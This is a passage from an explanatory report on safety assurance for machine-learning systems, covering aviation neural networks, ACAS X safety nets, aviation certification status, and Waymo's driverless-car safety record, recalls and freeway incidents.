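sum over k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k)

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. The result meets the target if *p* is at most about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which allows the network to miss one image in ten and gives about one missed sign in 20,000.

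The calculation is valid only if successive images of the same sign are independent, but they are very similar. Suppose the network misses every image of one sign in ten and detects all the others. It still misses 10% of images, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and concludes that the formula can be used to set requirements but not to verify that a finished system meets them.

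Pai also calculates that 26,393 independent test images would be enough to estimate the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points. Twelve images of the same sign would not count as 12 independent images. By the 3/n rule, testing the complete system against its target would take about 15,000 taxi operations without a missed sign.

This is the only one of the four papers that connects a network's performance to a probability of failure in operation, but it specifies that probability without demonstrating it. The Board's target for landing is also 2,000 times stricter than the target for the sign detector.

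### Storing every known error

For some networks, engineers can find every error in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studied simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. The designers of ACAS X calculated the best advice for each combination of positions, speeds and other quantities, and stored it in a table. Even a reduced table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, more than current avionics computers have.

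A *safety net* compresses the table:

1. Engineers train networks to reproduce the table.
2. They run the networks on every entry and compare the answers.
3. They store the correct answer for each entry that a network gets wrong.
4. In flight, the system checks the stored entries first and uses a network only if it finds no match.

| Version | Networks | Table entries | Networks correct | Total size |
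|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal manoeuvres | 40 | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| Vertical manoeuvres | 9 | 36 million | 97.77% | 223 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every entry. A worse network lengthens the list of stored errors but does not make the system less accurate, so the argument that the system reproduces the table can rest on the safety net. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's objectives by construction. One objective requires a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than in training, but theoretical limits for large networks are usually too loose to help.

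The guarantee applies only at the table's entries. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest entry, and the advice may be wrong if the table is wrong or if rounding changes which advice is correct. Exact agreement with the table therefore does not mean that the probability of failure in flight is zero, and the work includes no estimate of that probability.

The method needs a set of inputs small enough to check completely and a known correct answer for each. Camera images meet neither condition. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, and if each can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. A safety net might suit a learned flare controller with three inputs, such as height, descent rate and airspeed, because 100 levels for each would give only a million combinations. But the conventional flare rule is already simple, so there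 is little reason to replace it with a network.

### What regulators accept

A landing system whose failure could destroy the aircraft would normally need software at assurance level A, the strictest. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, EASA will initially accept no machine learning at level A or B, and will consider only networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service. EASA also does not allow the level to be lowered merely because the network is one part of a larger system, so adding a checker would not automatically make a landing network eligible.

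| Document | Scope | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 2 | AI that assists people or works with them | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA's proposed amendment NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed in November 2025 |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation and more types of AI | Released for comment in June 2026 |
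| FAA's AI safety roadmap | Principles for approving AI, without detailed rules | Published in 2024 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Development of machine learning for aviation | Draft |

EASA says the proposed amendment responds to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that it covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Bailey (2025) wrote in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a further proposal in 2026 would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

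Proposed Issue 03 is more relevant to landing without a pilot because it covers operations in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA took comments on the proposal until 12 August. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Authorities should ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Regulators faced the same question about pilots taking over from fail-passive autopilots in fog.

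The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. Under its roadmap, it favours existing safety methods wherever they work and starts with functions whose failure would do little harm. It will initially approve only networks that stop learning before they enter service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft industry standard focuses on the development process instead of the finished product. The agency expects applicants to provide evidence such as a network's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

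A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, is writing that standard. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in mid-2027.

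The clearest regulatory agreement so far concerns a network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The network is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on how the company could show compliance with the rules, and the FAA recorded the method in an approved issue paper, a document for settling unusual certification questions. Approving the method is a step short of certifying a product.

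Joint research by the Swiss company Daedalean and the FAA included flight tests of a neural network that guided an aircraft to a runway, according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*. But Daedalean chose an easier product for its first certification, a camera system that helps pilots of small aircraft spot other traffic. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the company expected approval by early 2025. In an interview with Scerri at the 2025 Paris Airshow, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur said the company had developed a certification method with both regulators.

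Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025. Neither regulator appears to have announced approval of Daedalean's traffic detector, or of any neural network that lands an airliner.

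## Driverless cars and authority granted on an operating record

Learned systems already drive cars on public roads with nobody on board ready to take over. The best-documented example is Waymo, whose cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo's stated goal is "absence of unreasonable risk", whereas automatic landing has numerical limits. To argue that it meets this goal, the company relies partly on duplicated equipment, as autoland designers did, and partly on tests, but most of the public evidence is the cars' record on the road.

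### Bringing the car to a stop

Waymo's cars have backup steering, braking, power and computing, as well as sensors with overlapping views. According to *Waymo's Backup Systems*, a second computer runs all the time and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the main one has failed. This backup only has to stop the car safely, unlike the VC10's standby channel, which had to complete the landing.

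A car braking from 65 mph at a fifth of gravity still needs about 15 seconds and 700 feet to stop. An airliner takes about as long to descend the last 200 feet. The steering and brakes that remain after a fault must work until the car has stopped, so the stop has to be fail-operational. For physical faults, the autoland arithmetic applies almost unchanged, and so do the cautions about shared causes and latent faults.

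A driverless car is usually safe once it has stopped, so its designers can make stopping the response to almost any detected fault. An aircraft in the flare has no equivalent safe state. However, a car that stops in a live lane becomes an obstacle. Understanding AI describes a Waymo that stopped partly between two lanes, where a driver trying to get past scraped its side. Another Waymo braked suddenly for a cat in Phoenix, and several cars ran into it and one another.

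The car also has no equivalent of the pilot who can respond to an autoland warning. Waymo's remote staff can give a car information when it meets a confusing situation, but giving information is different from catching a fault within seconds.

A backup computer helps only with failures it can detect. A main computer that has stopped responding is much easier to detect than one that is working but steers the car between traffic cones.

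### Mobileye's multiplication

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving equipment, has proposed reducing perception errors by using two redundant systems, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar. Each builds a complete picture of the surroundings, and engineers can test each separately. If each makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will make one in the same hour once in 100 million hours.

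In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua put the death rate for human drivers at about one per million hours of driving and argued that society would expect machines to be 1,000 times safer. Demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would mean starting again. They calculated that if camera, radar and lidar systems voted, about 100,000 test samples for each would be enough, instead of a billion for the combined system.

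They did not assume complete independence. They required only that any two systems fail together no more than *c* times as often as independent ones would. If each fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least two of the three fail is then at most:

3 × c × p²

If *p* is one in 100,000 and the target is one in a billion, *c* can be no more than about 3.3, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.00002. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues compared had a correlation of 0.16 even within 10 metres, about 7,000 times as high. Their figure counts ordinary misses at single moments, and rare, sustained errors might be less correlated. But to measure *c* for those rare errors, engineers would have to observe enough joint failures, which at the target rate would take the billions of hours of observation that the method was meant to avoid.

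Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that bad weather affects both cameras and lidar but causes them to make different mistakes. In fog, a camera may miss an object, while lidar may report one that does not exist. This is plausible for fog, but a van hides a pedestrian from both sensors until the pedestrian steps out.

Separate systems are still useful when one breaks, because the other can guide the car to a stop. They help little when both represent the road correctly but the driving software makes a bad decision, as in several of Waymo's recalls.

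### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers as follows:

1. It counts crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault, using the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).
2. It takes police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
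3. It raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police.
4. It adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. At the human rate, they would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes instead of about 180.

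The result does not depend on any one adjustment. Without the third step, the human rate would be about 2.6, and the reduction would still be about 74%. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected crashes, so the total depends heavily on that city's benchmark. But even the smallest reduction among the five cities, in Los Angeles, was 65%.

The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, and Waymo could not adjust it for time of day. Comparing Waymo with people driving recent models helps with the problem of old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on pricing insurance for driverless cars, cites such a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims.

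An independent study using a broader measure found a smaller benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers'.

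The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Sudden or unnecessary stops can cause these crashes, and Waymo's count includes crashes where another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo. The overall reduction therefore already accounts for much of the harm from stopping in the road.

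### Too few miles to count deaths

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have had, which works out to about 3 crashes instead of 58. It does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the US rate as roughly 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have three or four fatal crashes in 271 million miles. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so the rate on Waymo's streets may differ. But even if the expected number were exactly 3.4, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about a third of the time.

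Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many of the human mistakes that cause fatal crashes, but much weaker evidence about fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

### What an update does to the record

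The 271 million miles combine many versions of the software. Waymo points out that separating them by release would leave too few miles for reliable comparisons, and that researchers also pool different versions of other safety equipment, such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling gives a fair estimate of the fleet's past effect on safety, but a new release starts with no miles.

A 2025 Waymo update shows how new software can disrupt behaviour that had worked before. Waymo's software already had a feature to stop the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, it sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025),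 the behaviour appeared only with that release. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations but no collisions.

Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported school bus safety violations had occurred after the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

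A worse software release would show up in the road record sooner through common crashes than through rare ones. Waymo's cars drove roughly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At the average rate, they would have about 2.7 injury crashes a week, so a release that doubled the rate would probably stand out within a month or two. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths happen only about twice a year. A doubling of that rate could take years to detect, and by then Waymo would have replaced the software many times.

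Evidence about a new release therefore has to come mainly from tests before it goes into service. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one such test, in which engineers run the candidate software through simulated conflicts and compare the resulting collisions and serious injuries with set criteria. A good record on the road supports this process as a whole, because the process approved every release in the record. But a test scored only on collisions would not fail a car that passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

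### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven too few freeway miles. In 2026 they repeatedly entered freeway lanes that road crews had closed:

- **April:** In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes.
- **18 May:** In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June.
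- **1 October to 9 November:** After the update, Waymo recorded 11 more closed-lane incidents, three of them on the last day.
- **10 November:** A car tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that they had continued despite the steps taken after May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide but continued to operate on city streets.

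Waymo filed two recalls the following week, bringing the total to five in a year.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars could do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Pass a school bus while its red lights were flashing |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Enter a freeway construction zone at speed |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving |
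| November 2026 | 4,488 | Fail to stay stopped for an officer directing traffic |

Waymo corrected the last of these before filing the recall. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's interim remedy for the closed lanes was to keep its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent one.

Duplicate computers would not have prevented this behaviour, and better sensors would have prevented only some of it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars entered construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In the flood recall, a car could detect that a lane might be impassable and still drive into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

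Road closures are common on freeways, so the incidents are a bad sign for how the cars would handle rarer situations. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, so they would not have changed the injury rate even if it had included freeways. They are still useful evidence, as near misses between autopilot lanes are, and the DMV acted on them without waiting for a road worker to be killed.

### A measured average and a bound on catastrophe

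The injury comparison estimates an average over many ordinary trips, while the autoland limits cap how often something very rare may happen. At an assumed 15 mph in city traffic, 271 million miles is about 18 million hours. If a particular kind of disaster had never occurred in that time, the 3/*n* rule would show only that it happens less than about once in 6 million hours. An airliner's limit for a catastrophic failure is more than 160 times stricter than that.

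Suppose human drivers cause 12.5 deaths per billion miles, and a driverless fleet cuts this to 2.5. Suppose also that, on average once every 10 billion miles, a faulty update makes many cars malfunction at once and kills 100 people. That adds an average of 10 deaths per billion miles, which cancels the whole benefit. Yet the fleet would have a 97% chance of driving its first 271 million miles without such a disaster.

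Human drivers make most of their mistakes separately, but thousands of cars with the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, as the seven cars in the Bay Area did on a small scale.

A good average safety record can justify letting the cars continue on similar streets, in similar weather, with software that has passed the same tests. The people at risk would otherwise face human drivers, who injure people more often. Most failures harm no more than a few people, and a regulator can withdraw permission when warning signs appear, as California did for freeways.

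The same average gives much less support for extending the cars' authority to freeways or snow. The Trident's clear-weather landings were useful evidence for fog because the autopilot's task hardly changed. But driving on city streets does not test how a car responds to a closed freeway lane. A company can gather evidence for each extension separately, starting with a safety driver on board.

When one failure could kill hundreds of people, or when nobody could intervene after the first warning sign, permission to operate requires a bound on catastrophe as well as a good average record. A software update sent to every car at once may be such a case, even if each car's ordinary driving is not. Waymo installed its school bus correction in stages over 12 days. Staging limits how many cars a bad release can affect before somebody notices, provided the fault appears while only a few cars have the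 update.
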